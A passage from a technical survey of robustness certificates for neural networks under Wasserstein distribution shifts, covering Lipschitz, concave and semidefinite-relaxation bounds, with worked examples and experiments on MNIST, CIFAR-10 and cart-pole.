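The test-set bound needs no statistical correction, but it requires the examples' labels. For new inputs whose labels are unknown, Sinha and colleagues suggest using assigned labels, such as the model's own predictions. The bound then limits how far perturbations can raise the loss measured against those assigned labels, but gives no information about whether the labels are correct.

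A test set can also support a claim about the population without a covering number. If nobody used the test set to choose θ or γ, the surrogates of the test examples are independent draws from one distribution. If the loss also lies between 0 and M, so do the surrogates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the population average then exceeds the test average by at most M√(t/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), where n is now the number of test examples. For M = 10, 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, this term is about 0.15. Adding it to the test-set certificate bounds the worst-case loss around the population, and the term does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

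This correction is small enough to use in practice, but it requires a known upper bound on the loss. The logarithmic loss has no upper bound unless the inputs and weights are bounded, and even then the bound may be high. The correction also requires the true surrogates, which gradient ascent may not find.

### When the surrogate is too low

If gradient ascent stops at a local maximum below the global one, the computed surrogate is too low, and a certificate based on it may fall below the true worst-case loss.

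This happens with the loss sin z + 0.2z at γ = 0.02, where gradient ascent gives a surrogate of 1.30 instead of the correct 1.95. For a radius of 10, the supposed certificate is 0.02 × 10 + 1.30 = 1.50. But an adversary who moves 30% of the probability to 7.74 and the rest to 1.70 stays within that radius and reaches an expected loss of 1.69. The correct surrogate gives a valid bound of 2.15.

Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate concavity check that computes second derivatives only at the training points. This check would miss the problem in this example. The loss minus the penalty curves downwards at the data point, where its second derivative is −0.02, and curves upwards only further away, between the peaks.

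Their MNIST network passed the check on 98% of the training images. Using the largest possible loss, M, as the surrogate for the other 2% keeps the bound valid, because a surrogate can never exceed M. This adds at most 0.02 × M to the bound, or 0.2 if M is 10. At the lower penalty, where over 10% of the images failed, the same substitution could add more than 1 for the same M. It also doesn't establish whether the function is concave everywhere for the images that passed.

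Proving concavity requires an upper limit on the curvature of the loss over all inputs. We can compute such a limit from the weights of a smooth network, but it may be far above the actual curvature. Suppose we could prove only L ≤ 5 in the example, where the true value is 1. Certifying at γ = 5 then gives a bound of 1.64 at ρ = 0.3, nearly twice the true worst-case loss of 0.854.

Other methods that rely on the achieved radius are subject to the same condition. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) studies models that must work on kinds of data absent from their training. It states that its perturbed distribution is exactly the worst one in a ball of the achieved radius, which is true only if the inner search finds the global maxima.

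### Experiments with small networks

The 2018 version of the paper by Sinha and colleagues tests the method on a synthetic classification task, MNIST and a control problem. Its networks are small by today's standards, so the results don't show how often the inner problem would be concave for larger ones.

In the synthetic task, points in the plane follow a normal distribution and are labelled by whether they lie inside a circle of radius √2. The researchers removed all points between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the centre, which left a wide gap between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points were in the inner class. They trained networks with two hidden layers, of four and two units, in three ways: ordinary training, training on fast gradient perturbations, and fixed-penalty training with γ = 2. The fast gradient perturbations were the same size as the achieved radius of the fixed-penalty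 model.

Since most points are inside the circle, a robust classifier should place its boundary towards the outer edge of the gap. Fixed-penalty training moved the boundary further out than the other two methods. Its boundary was nearly symmetric around the centre with ELU units but uneven with ReLU units. The researchers attribute the unevenness to the lack of a guarantee for the inner search with ReLU units.

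They also compared the certificate with the worst-case loss on test data. For the ELU network, the certificate nearly equaled the measured loss near the achieved radius and exceeded it at other radii. In the MNIST plot, the certificate also bounded the test loss.

Both plots leave out the error term ε_n(t), so the plotted line is a bound for the training sample, and Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee that it also bounds the loss around the test set. The researchers measured the worst-case loss by solving the penalised problem on the test data for a range of penalties. If that search missed the highest peaks, the measured loss would be too low and the certificate would look safer than it was.

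The MNIST experiments used a network with three convolutional layers and ELU units. They compared fixed-penalty training with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. The first kind takes a single fast gradient step, and the second repeats such steps. The third, the projected gradient method, also takes repeated steps but moves the input back whenever it exceeds the allowed distance. All iterative methods took 15 steps. Every model classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly, so the differences appeared only under attack.

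Under projected gradient attacks, all four robust models made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the fixed-penalty model made the fewest. This was true whether the attacks were limited by Euclidean distance or by the largest change to any pixel, although the fixed-penalty model was trained only against the Euclidean kind. The certificate bounds the average loss, not these error rates, which a stronger attack might raise.

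The researchers then ran the penalised adversary on all five models at the same penalties. The average cost of its perturbations differed by orders of magnitude between models and was lowest for the fixed-penalty model at almost every penalty. A low cost means that the loss is flat around the test images. They also lowered the penalty until each model misclassified an image of an 8. The fixed-penalty model's altered image looked to them like a plausible 3, and its errors on other digits seemed similarly reasonable.

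The advantage disappeared for larger perturbations. When the researchers halved γ for training and tested against stronger attacks, the methods became harder to tell apart. In another comparison, they trained the rival methods to resist attacks that could change every pixel by a limited amount. Fixed-penalty training matched these methods when the changes allowed in training were small, but when they were large, it did better on unaltered images and against imperceptible attacks and worse against large attacks, especially those that limited the largest pixel change. The researchers conclude that their method is a heuristic like the others when the allowed changes are that large.

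The control problem was to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. An episode ended after 400 steps, or earlier if the pole fell too far or the cart moved too far from its starting point. The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. For the robust agent, they replaced each simulated next state with a nearby one that had a lower reward, which here means that the pole leaned further from the vertical. They then changed the physics and measured the average episode length over 1,000 trials:

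| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The experiment changed the pole's mass and length by a factor of 2 and gravity by a factor of 5. In the three easier environments, with a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity, both agents lasted all 400 steps. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the perturbations made it explore more.

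These are the largest improvements in the paper, but they have no certificate. The researchers didn't calculate whether the altered physics fell within a given Wasserstein ball. They also compared the robust agent only with an ordinary one, because the fast gradient method has no obvious equivalent budget in this setting.

### Newer statistical guarantees

Later researchers have tried to avoid radii that depend on the dimension of the data. Gao (2020) shows in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a much smaller ball is enough to bound the population expected loss. For Wasserstein distances of order 1 to 2, the radius can be of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors and a remainder of order 1/n. The result holds for all parameters at once, under conditions on the loss and the data distribution. With 10,000 data points and 20 coordinates, the dimension-dependent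 rate n^(−1/20) is 0.63, while 1/√n is 0.01.

Such a small ball usually doesn't contain the population distribution, and it doesn't need to. The worst-case loss over a small ball is roughly the sample average plus the radius times a measure of how steep the loss is. This measure is the Lipschitz constant for order 1 and the root mean square of the gradient for order 2. Gao shows that the same steepness limits the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n, so a radius of order 1/√n is enough to cover the error. Earlier researchers had proved this rate only for linear models or, for general losses, in the limit of infinitely many data points.

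This use of the ball protects against overfitting, but it doesn't certify robustness to a shift. The whole radius covers sampling error, so the resulting bound applies to the loss on data from the original population. Bounding the effect of a shift of size 0.1 requires a bound over a ball whose radius stays fixed as n grows.

Not every recent guarantee achieves the faster rate. In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, a 2026 paper on learning optimisation algorithms from examples, the radius still shrinks like N^(−1/q), where N is the number of training problems and q is the dimension of the data describing each one. The paper calls this radius potentially conservative and chooses the one for its experiments by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out data. The guarantee may therefore not cover the radius used in the experiments, because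 it is proved for the theorem's radius.

*Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026) studies transformer training. Transformers are the networks behind current language models. The paper shows that the expected loss of a robust solution exceeds the lowest possible expected loss by at most 2Lρ, where L is a Lipschitz constant and ρ is the radius. This limits how much robust training can increase the expected loss on the original population, but it doesn't give a value for the worst-case loss of a given transformer.

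*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) compares the lowest achievable worst-case loss on the sample with the lowest on the population, for a fixed radius. Its guarantees allow transport costs that earlier ones didn't cover. For instance, the transport cost can be zero for moves up to a distance δ and depend only on the excess for longer moves, which lets an adversary go slightly beyond the usual pointwise limit to reach a very damaging input just outside it. The loss must be bounded and change at a limited rate with the input, but need not be convex.

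If the loss lies between 0 and β, the probability that a given one of the two minimum values exceeds the other by at least 2D_n + ε is at most exp(−2nε²/β²). Here D_n measures the complexity of the model class, much as the covering number does in Theorem 3. For β = 10 and 60,000 data points, ε = 0.062 makes this probability at most 1%. Whether the bound is useful for a deep network therefore depends almost entirely on D_n, which is small only with far more data or tight limits on the network. Birrell and Shen also prove that an exact minimiser on the sample nearly minimises the worst-case loss on the population, but training a deep network doesn't generally find an exact minimiser.

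Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) study neural networks directly, including fixed-penalty training, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*. They limit the network's Lipschitz constant and bound how far its worst-case loss exceeds the best possible, even if the network cannot represent the true relationship exactly. Up to a logarithmic factor, this bound shrinks like n^(−α/(2d+3α)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the true relationship is. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, 60,000 examples and α = 1, the expression equals 0.993, and halving it would take 2^1571 times as many examples. A much smoother relationship would make the bound shrink faster, but nobody knows α for real images.

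None of these theorems alone gives a usable worst-case number for a trained deep network. Using the held-out test set comes closer, because its statistical correction doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels. However, this still requires a provable upper bound on each surrogate.

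## Upper bounds from how fast the loss can grow

We can bound a surrogate without finding the worst perturbation. Suppose the loss never rises by more than G per unit of distance, and the transport cost is the squared distance. A move of length d then gains the adversary at most Gd − γd², which is never more than G²/(4γ). Every surrogate therefore satisfies

φ_γ(θ; Z_i) ≤ ℓ(θ; Z_i) + G²/(4γ).

At the radius ρ = ε², the certificate adds γε² to the average surrogate. With γ = G/(2ε), this gives the Lipschitz bound from the first section, average loss + Gε, which is exact for some convex losses. Unlike the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, the Lipschitz bound needs neither gradient ascent nor a smooth loss, so it covers ReLU networks. It holds for every order p, and G can be any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

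### A steep slope somewhere else

The Lipschitz bound can be loose because it uses the steepest slope anywhere, even if the data lie where the loss is flat. An example is the loss sin z + 0.2z again, with the data point at the local minimum z ≈ −1.77. The slope is cos z + 0.2, so G = 1.2. At p = 2 and ε ≈ 0.775, the bound allows an increase of 1.2 × 0.775 = 0.93. The adversary does best by moving the whole point to the right by 0.775, but this raises the loss by only about 0.29. A gradient estimate is too low, because the gradient at the data point is zero.

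*Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler example for p = 1. The loss is |x| between −1 and 1 and has a slope of magnitude ½ outside that interval. With a single data point at 2, the worst-case loss exceeds the loss at the data point by exactly ε/2 at every radius ε. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so the bound allows an increase of ε, twice the true value. The bound is loose because the loss is steepest around 0, where it is also lowest, so moving the data point there would reduce the loss.

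### Multiplying the layers

For a deep network, even the Lipschitz constant is hard to find. The usual substitute is a product with one factor for each layer, which limits how much that layer can stretch distances. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the factor is the matrix's operator norm, the most by which it can lengthen a vector. For Euclidean distance, repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose gives a good estimate of this norm. A ReLU has a factor of 1.

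The product is cheap to compute, but the worst directions of different layers need not line up. Consider a block that computes

x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

The two-unit network relu(x) − relu(−x) returns its input unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its first layer maps x to (x, −x), and its second layer subtracts one unit's output from the other's. Each layer has norm √2, so multiplying the norms gives an upper bound of 2. This bound is too large because it allows for both units being on at once, which never happens. Ten such networks in a row still return x, but the product of their norms is 1,024.

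### The concave certificate

A less wasteful bound keeps track of how far the adversary has to go for each increase in the loss. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, starts with a growth function for each data point,

Δ_i(t) = the largest value of ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ; Z_i) over inputs z within distance t of Z_i.

Let Δ_max(t) be the largest of these values over all data points. For finite p, a move of distance t costs s = t^p, so we can write the growth in terms of cost as f(s) = Δ_max(s^(1/p)). The least concave majorant C of f is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below f. Its graph looks like a string stretched tightly over the graph of f. The certificate is

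worst-case loss ≤ average loss + C(ε^p).

The proof takes three steps. Choose any distribution in the ball and a transport plan M that reaches it at an average cost of at most ε^p. (If no plan attains the limit exactly, a plan that comes arbitrarily close will do.)

1. A move of cost s raises the loss by at most f(s), which is at most C(s).
2. The expected increase in the loss is therefore at most E_M[C(s)]. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average, so E_M[C(s)] ≤ C(E_M[s]).
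3. The average cost E_M[s] is at most ε^p and C never decreases, so the expected increase is at most C(ε^p).

The proof does not require the loss to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz, and the inputs may be unbounded. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant G and p = 1, then f(s) ≤ Gs. The line Gs is concave, so C lies on or below it, and the certificate is never worse than the Lipschitz bound.

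In the example of Le and colleagues, the growth function at the data point is t/2. It is already concave, so the certificate gives the exact increase, ε/2. For sin z + 0.2z at the local minimum, the growth function is

Δ(t) = 0.98(1 − cos t) + 0.2(t − sin t)

until the first peak, at t ≈ 3.54. For p = 2 and ε ≈ 0.775, C touches f, and the certificate gives the true increase of 0.29. For p = 1, the growth function starts out convex, so C follows a straight line from the origin up to t ≈ 2.62. At ε = 0.775, that line has a height of 0.67. The order-1 adversary can achieve this increase by moving about 30% of the probability a distance of 2.62.

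### Where the concave certificate is exact

With a single data point, the certificate always equals the worst-case loss. Every point on the majorant lies on the graph of f, lies on a chord between two points of the graph, or is a limit of such points. The adversary can reach a point on a chord by splitting the probability between two destinations.

With several data points, one vulnerable example can make the bound very loose. Suppose 100 points have a loss of 0, and a region where the loss is 1 lies at a distance of 1 from one of them and 100 from the others. For p = 1 and ε = 1, the adversary's budget is just enough to move the vulnerable point and 1% of the probability at each of the others into that region, which raises the expected loss by 0.0199. But Δ_max jumps to 1 at a distance of 1, so the certificate bounds the increase only by 1, which is about 50 times too large. Using a separate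 majorant for each data point and finding the division of the budget that gives the largest total would be exact, by the duality formula.

Chu also proves a lower bound. The adversary gives every data point the same budget ε^p, leaves part of its probability in place and moves the rest to one destination. Moving at a cost of u ≥ ε^p is affordable for a fraction ε^p/u of the probability. Writing f_i(u) = Δ_i(u^(1/p)), the increase in the worst-case loss is therefore at least

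average over i of the largest value of (ε^p/u) · f_i(u) over u ≥ ε^p.

In the example with 100 points, this gives 0.0199, the exact increase. In other cases the lower bound is too low, because it never splits a point's probability between two new locations. Suppose there is one data point, and the loss rises by 2 at a distance of 1 and by 3 at a distance of 3. For p = 1 and ε = 2, the lower bound is 2. Moving half of the probability to each distance also moves it an average distance of 2, but raises the average loss by 2.5, which is the certificate's value.

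Chu shows that, for finite p, the two bounds are either both finite at every radius or both infinite at every radius, even when they differ. They therefore always determine whether the worst-case loss is finite.

Evaluating the growth function exactly requires finding the worst input within each distance of each data point. This makes the exact concave certificate NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks, a difficulty the Lipschitz bound avoids.

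### Adversarial scores for deep networks

Chu's tractable version replaces the growth function with an upper bound built layer by layer. An adversarial score of a function is a concave, never-decreasing function F such that moving the input by a distance t, from any starting point, changes the output by at most F(t). If F is a score for one layer and H is a score for the next, then H(F(t)) is a score for the two together. This gives the Lipschitz product for layers that only multiply by a constant, and it can give a tighter bound for layers that level off.

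For a single tanh unit, whose output stays between −1 and 1, the score is 2 tanh(t/2). The network 3 tanh(10x) therefore has the score 6 tanh(5t), while its Lipschitz bound is 30t. At t = 0.1, the score is 2.77 and the Lipschitz bound is 3, and at t = 1, they are 6 and 30.

The improvement shrinks in wide layers because an adversary can spread the movement over many units so that none of them levels off. For n tanh units and Euclidean distance, the score is 2√n · tanh(t/(2√n)). At t = 4, this is 1.93 for one unit, 3.70 for 16 units and 3.99 for 1,024 units, compared with a Lipschitz bound of 4.

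Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a roughly fixed length, gives a larger improvement. Chu's score for the rescaling step is t/√(t²/(4n) + c), where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With n = 100 and c = 0.00001, the score at t = 1 is about 20, compared with a Lipschitz bound of 316. Almost all of this improvement comes from the limit on the output's length. Each rescaled vector has length at most 10, so no two can be more than 20 apart.

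For ReLU units, linear layers and the cross-entropy loss (the logarithmic loss applied to a classifier's raw outputs), the score equals the Lipschitz bound. The layer-by-layer version therefore doesn't improve the bound for an ordinary ReLU classifier.

The score also has to hold for every starting point, so it loses information about where the data lie. For sin z + 0.2z, the steepest climb of length t is centred on z = 0, and the score is 2 sin(t/2) + 0.2t up to t = π. The following table compares the bounds on the increase in loss with the true increases at the local minimum:

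| ε | True increase, p = 2 | True increase, p = 1 | Adversarial score | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.775 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.59 | 3.60 |

The score is barely better than the Lipschitz bound at the smaller radius, but it is close to the true increase at the larger one because the loss cannot stay steep over that distance. The score does not depend on p, so it does not get tighter at p = 2, where the ball is smaller.

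### Regression and classification with scores

For regression, Chu combines the network's score with a score for the error measure. This gives finite bounds for some losses that have no Lipschitz constant, such as the square root of the absolute error. This loss becomes infinitely steep as the error approaches zero, so its Lipschitz bound is infinite, but its score is √t. If the labels are fixed and the network's outputs change by at most twice the distance between inputs, the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by at most √(2ε), which is 0.2 at ε = 0.02.

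Chu tested the regression bound on a neural network that predicted the shortest travel time to the centre of Madrid from a point's coordinates. The data were 1,000 random points in the road network. The neural network had two layers of 16 tanh units, and the loss was the absolute error. At ε = 0.001, the score stayed well below the Lipschitz bound during training. All three measures of sensitivity that Chu tracked, including a gradient estimate, rose as the training loss fell.

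The adversary in this experiment could also change the recorded travel times, at a cost of 0.0001 per unit. The whole budget allows a change of 10 units, so any valid bound on the increase in loss must be at least 10, even for a network that ignores its input. Chu compares the bounds with each other but not with the true worst-case loss, so the experiment shows that the score is tighter than the Lipschitz bound but not how tight it is.

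For classification, Chu's bound covers losses that are a sum of the network's outputs weighted by the label. If labels are fixed, the loss has the same score as the network. If the adversary can also change labels, each unit of change uses κ of the budget, and no output exceeds M in size, then using τ of the budget on labels raises the loss by at most Mτ/κ. The bound is the largest value of F(ε − τ) + Mτ/κ for τ between 0 and ε.

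Chu's classification experiment measured the gap between training and test accuracy for convolutional networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images with single-step adversarial perturbations. The standard network had two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 1,024 units and an output layer. Variants had two to six layers and 196 to 3,136 input pixels. The gap did not grow sharply with width or depth, and it was larger for the smallest images than for the largest. These findings are about generalisation on small datasets. The experiment did not evaluate the upper bound or measure how close a certificate comes to the worst-case loss.

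Chu also argues that the certificate gives generalisation bounds without a separate penalty for width or depth. The argument uses a ball large enough to contain the population, which requires a radius of order N^(−1/n) for N samples with n coordinates. For a network the size of GPT-3, with n = 12,288 and a billion samples, Chu calculates this factor as 0.998, compared with 8.13 for the corresponding factor in earlier bounds. But a single sample would give 1, so a billion samples reduce the radius by only 0.2%. Depth still matters through the product of the layer norms, which both figures omit. If each of 96 layers has a norm of 1.1, the product is about 9,400.

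### One hidden layer as a quadratic problem

ReLU networks need a different way to improve on the layer product. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

g(x) = v_1 max(0, w_1 · x) + … + v_m max(0, w_m · x).

Away from the kinks, the network's gradient is s_1v_1w_1 + … + s_mv_mw_m, where s_j is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the greatest length this vector can have over all choices of zeros and ones. The squared length is a sum of terms in the products s_js_k, so maximizing it is a quadratic problem in 0-1 variables. A semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum without comparing all 2^m choices.

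Suppose there are three hidden units, every v_j is 1, and the w_j are vectors of length 1 in the plane at angles of 120° to each other. We can write s_j = (1 + u_j)/2, where u_j is 1 or −1. The three vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of the gradient is

¼ (3 − u_1u_2 − u_2u_3 − u_1u_3).

Three signs cannot all differ from each other, so the squared length is largest when one differs from the other two. That maximum is 1, so the Lipschitz constant is also 1. The relaxation replaces each sign with a vector of length 1 and each product of signs with a dot product. The vectors can be 120° apart, which makes each dot product −½ and the squared length 1.125. The relaxation therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant by √1.125, or about 1.06. The layer product is √1.5 × √3, or about 2.12.

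The relaxed problem is convex when the unknown is the matrix of dot products between the vectors. This matrix has ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and the quantity to maximise is linear in its entries. Every choice of signs is also a choice of vectors, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the true one.

In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used a relaxation of this kind to train and certify networks with one hidden layer. Their adversary could change every pixel by a limited amount, and they bounded the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of its Euclidean length. A bound on the gradient that holds everywhere is also a Lipschitz constant, so the same calculation gives a certificate for Wasserstein balls.

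### Low-rank factorisation

For m hidden units, the matrix of dot products has about m² entries, which is too many for standard semidefinite programming solvers when m is large. Burer–Monteiro factorisation stores the vectors instead and limits them to a small number of dimensions. For 500 hidden units, the full matrix has 250,000 entries, while vectors with 30 dimensions need only 15,000 numbers.

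The search over vectors is no longer convex, and stopping it early gives a value that is too low. In the example with three units, suppose the search stops with one vector at 0° and two at 90°. Their dot products are 0, 0 and 1, which gives a squared length of 0.5, below the true value of 1. A certificate therefore also needs a proof that the relaxed maximum is no higher. Here a short one is available, because

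½(u_1² + u_2² + u_3²) + u_1u_2 + u_2u_3 + u_1u_3 = ½(u_1 + u_2 + u_3)² ≥ 0.

Each u_j² is 1, so −u_1u_2 − u_2u_3 − u_1u_3 is at most 1.5, and the squared length is at most 1.125. The same argument works for vectors. In larger problems, an algorithm has to find the multipliers that replace the three coefficients of ½, and an eigenvalue calculation checks that the resulting expression is never negative.

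Wang and colleagues bound the robust surrogate of a ReLU network with one hidden layer by the ordinary loss plus a penalty, which they compute with a low-rank Burer–Monteiro factorisation. The bound G²/(4γ) from the start of this section shows how a limit on the slope can produce such a penalty. Training minimises the penalised loss and yields a certificate for the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball. The certificate covers several classes but requires fixed output weights, so training changes only the hidden layer.

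Their analysis of training is narrower. It covers two classes with a margin loss and assumes that a linear classifier could label all the training data correctly. The experiments used two-class tasks from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and a ten-class MNIST task to check whether the method can train a multiclass network. These tasks are far smaller than current applications of neural networks.

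Deeper networks need a different formulation, because their gradients multiply on-off variables from several layers and are no longer quadratic. One can instead treat every unit's output as a variable. The equation y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0,

and these conditions are at most quadratic. A semidefinite relaxation again replaces products of variables with entries of a matrix, at the price of a gap between the relaxed and true maxima.

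*(DNN)²* (Rosen, 2026) narrows this gap with a doubly non-negative relaxation, which also requires the matrix entries to be non-negative. For example, suppose a, b and c are non-negative and their squares add up to 1. Then −(ab + bc + ca) is at most 0, but a semidefinite relaxation that ignores the signs gives an upper bound of 0.5. Requiring the entries that stand for ab, bc and ca to be non-negative lowers the bound to 0.

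The extra conditions make the problem too large for standard solvers at practical sizes, so Rosen also uses Burer–Monteiro factorisation. The extra conditions also allow many sets of multipliers, only some of which prove that the solution is optimal. Rosen searches for a valid set by maximising an eigenvalue. In the experiments, the bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite relaxation and often matched the exact solution. The method verifies a network's behaviour over a given set of inputs. Averaging its bounds over the data points would certify the model against a pointwise adversary, but not against one with a shared budget.

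### Bounds from activation regions

A bound that allows every on-off combination can include combinations that no input produces. For example, in the block that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), exactly one unit is on for any nonzero x, and the slope is 1. Optimising over all combinations also allows both units to be on, which gives a slope of 2, no better than the layer product.

A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that share the same on-off pattern. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, for all but a negligible set of networks, the Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm among the linear maps of these regions. In the second version of their paper (the current version has a different title and focus), Le and colleagues multiply this constant by √2 and use the product as G in the Lipschitz bound for Euclidean distance and the cross-entropy loss.

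A lower bound also holds for p = 1 on an unbounded input space. As with convex losses, the order-1 adversary gains most by sending a little probability very far, so only slopes that continue indefinitely matter. Let g be the fastest rate at which the raw output for a wrong class can gain on the output for the right class along a direction that never leaves its region. If the data contain an example of that right class, the worst-case loss is at least the average loss plus gε. When the steepest direction in the steepest region continues indefinitely and increases the gap between two classes as fast as possible, g equals G and the Lipschitz bound is exact.

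The two bounds can be far apart when the steep regions are small. For example, suppose a two-class network has the outputs b(x)/2 and −b(x)/2, where b(x) is the bump of height 1 between x = 0 and x = 2 from the discussion of convex losses. If a data point of the second class lies at 0, then g = 0 because the network is flat outside the bump, while G = 1. For ε = 3, the bounds on the increase in loss are therefore 0 and 3. The largest increase an adversary can cause is 0.62, by moving the point to the top of the bump.

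Le and colleagues illustrate the exact case with a classifier that has two inputs, two classes and one hidden layer of 8 units. As they include more regions, the lower bound rises until it meets the upper one. The units' eight boundary lines divide the input plane into at most 37 regions, few enough to check them all. A layer of 100 units with 20 inputs can have more than 5 × 10²⁰ regions. For larger networks, they suggest examining only the regions that contain data points. This gives a practical lower bound but not a certificate, which must also cover the regions without data.

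They state a similar theorem for networks with smooth units, where G is √2 times the largest norm of the network's derivative over all inputs. The upper bound is valid, but the lower bound as printed cannot hold at every radius, because it uses the steepest slope at any single input without requiring the slope to continue. A network with outputs tanh x and 0 is a counterexample. Its cross-entropy loss never exceeds 1.32, but its steepest slope in the theorem's sense is 1, so the stated lower bound on the worst-case loss exceeds 1.32 for any ε above 1.32.

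For transformers, Le and colleagues resort to a bound that is a product over layers. Each attention layer contributes a factor that can grow like the square root of the input size n, so the bound for H layers can grow like n^(H/2). For n = 196 and H = 12, this is about 6 × 10¹³, before counting the factors that depend on the weights. A certificate that large gives almost no information about the model's actual worst-case loss.

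## Approximations that help training but do not certify

Training can use a quantity that is not a provable bound, as long as it takes little computation at each step and tends to fall as the model becomes more robust. Such a quantity can come from gradients at the data points, averages over random perturbations or incomplete searches for the worst perturbation. A certificate depends only on the final parameters, so other methods can still certify a model trained this way.

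### The small-radius expansion

Over a short distance, the loss changes almost linearly. Let g_i be the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input at data point i. Moving that point a distance t_i in the worst direction raises the loss by about g_i t_i. An adversary with a small radius ε therefore maximises the average of g_i t_i while keeping the average of t_i^p at or below ε^p. Hölder's inequality, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, gives

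average of g_i t_i ≤ (average of g_i^q)^(1/q) · (average of t_i^p)^(1/p) ≤ εΥ,

where Υ is short for (average of g_i^q)^(1/q). The adversary reaches εΥ by choosing t_i = ε(g_i/Υ)^(q−1), so

worst-case loss = average loss + εΥ + o(ε),

where o(ε) is an error that shrinks faster than ε.

For p = 2, Υ is the root mean square of the gradient sizes, and each point moves in proportion to its gradient. For p = ∞, Υ is the average of the gradient sizes, and every point moves by ε. If distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the signs of the gradient's entries give the worst direction, and the expansion yields the fast gradient sign method.

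The estimate is close to the exact worst-case loss in the linear regression example with errors 1 and 7, θ = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1. The gradients of the squared error have lengths 10 and 70, so Υ = 50 for p = 2. The estimate is 25 + 5 = 30, and the exact worst-case loss is 30.25.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, take the expansion from earlier work by Bartl and colleagues and assume a Lipschitz loss and p > 1. Under these assumptions, an adversary gains little by moving probability a long way. It can move a fraction ε^p/D^p of the probability a distance D, but with Lipschitz constant G this raises the expected loss by at most Gε^p/D^(p−1). For p = 2, G = 1, D = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.0001, a hundredth of ε.

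For p = 1, the limit is Gε however far the adversary moves probability mass, so long moves can matter as much as short ones. In the earlier example with the loss max(0, z − 1) and unbounded inputs, the gradient at the data point is zero, but the order-1 adversary raises the expected loss by ε.

The expansion also requires a gradient at each data point. A ReLU network has one at almost every input, but if the loss is flat at the data point, the expansion misses a nearby kink, as gradient ascent does.

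### Why the estimate is not a bound

The expansion controls the error only in the limit, not at a particular radius, so Chu rejects it as an upper bound. The loss sin z + 0.2z has a local minimum at z ≈ −1.77, where the gradient is zero. The estimated increase is zero at every radius, but the true increase for p = 2 is 0.29 at ε = 0.775. The estimate can also be too high. At z = 0 the gradient is 1.2, so the estimate for ε = 0.531 is 0.637, while the true worst-case loss is 0.613.

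A training method that penalises εΥ can lower the penalty by making the loss flat at the training points, even if the loss rises steeply a short distance away.

If the loss is smooth, a correction for curvature turns the estimate into a certificate. For Euclidean distance and p ≥ 2,

worst-case loss ≤ average loss + εΥ + Lε²/2.

A move of length t raises the loss by at most g_i t + Lt²/2. The average of g_i t is at most εΥ by Hölder's inequality, and the average of t² is at most ε², so the average loss rises by at most εΥ + Lε²/2. At the local minimum, where L = 1, this bound is 0.30, close to the true increase of 0.29 and far below the Lipschitz bound of 0.93. In the regression example, L = 50 and the corrected value is exactly 30.25. As before, certification requires a provable value of L, which ReLU networks do not have.

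### A distributional attack

Bai and colleagues use the expansion to test networks. Their attack repeats small steps in which each image moves according to the formula for t_i, so images with larger gradients move further. A projection then rescales the perturbations to keep the whole set within the Wasserstein ball. Finding the optimal transport plan at every step would take a lot of computation, so they pair each image with its own perturbed version. This can only overstate the distance, so the perturbed images stay inside the ball.

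An attack on accuracy should not perturb images that the network already misclassifies. The cross-entropy loss is unsuitable because it keeps rising after an image is misclassified, and misclassified images tend to have large gradients. An existing alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), subtracts the highest output among the incorrect classes from the output for the correct class, then divides the result by the difference between the highest and third-highest outputs overall. The attack maximises the negative of this ratio. Bai and colleagues set this loss to zero for misclassified images and call the result ReDLR.

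The experiments compared distributional attacks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of pointwise attacks, on the CIFAR-10 test set. The networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to resist pointwise attacks. The table gives the average accuracy under each attack. The first budget is a pixel change of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, and the second is a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The distributional attacks use p = 2.

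| Attack | Pixel change, 8/255 | Euclidean distance, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.7% | 75.8% |
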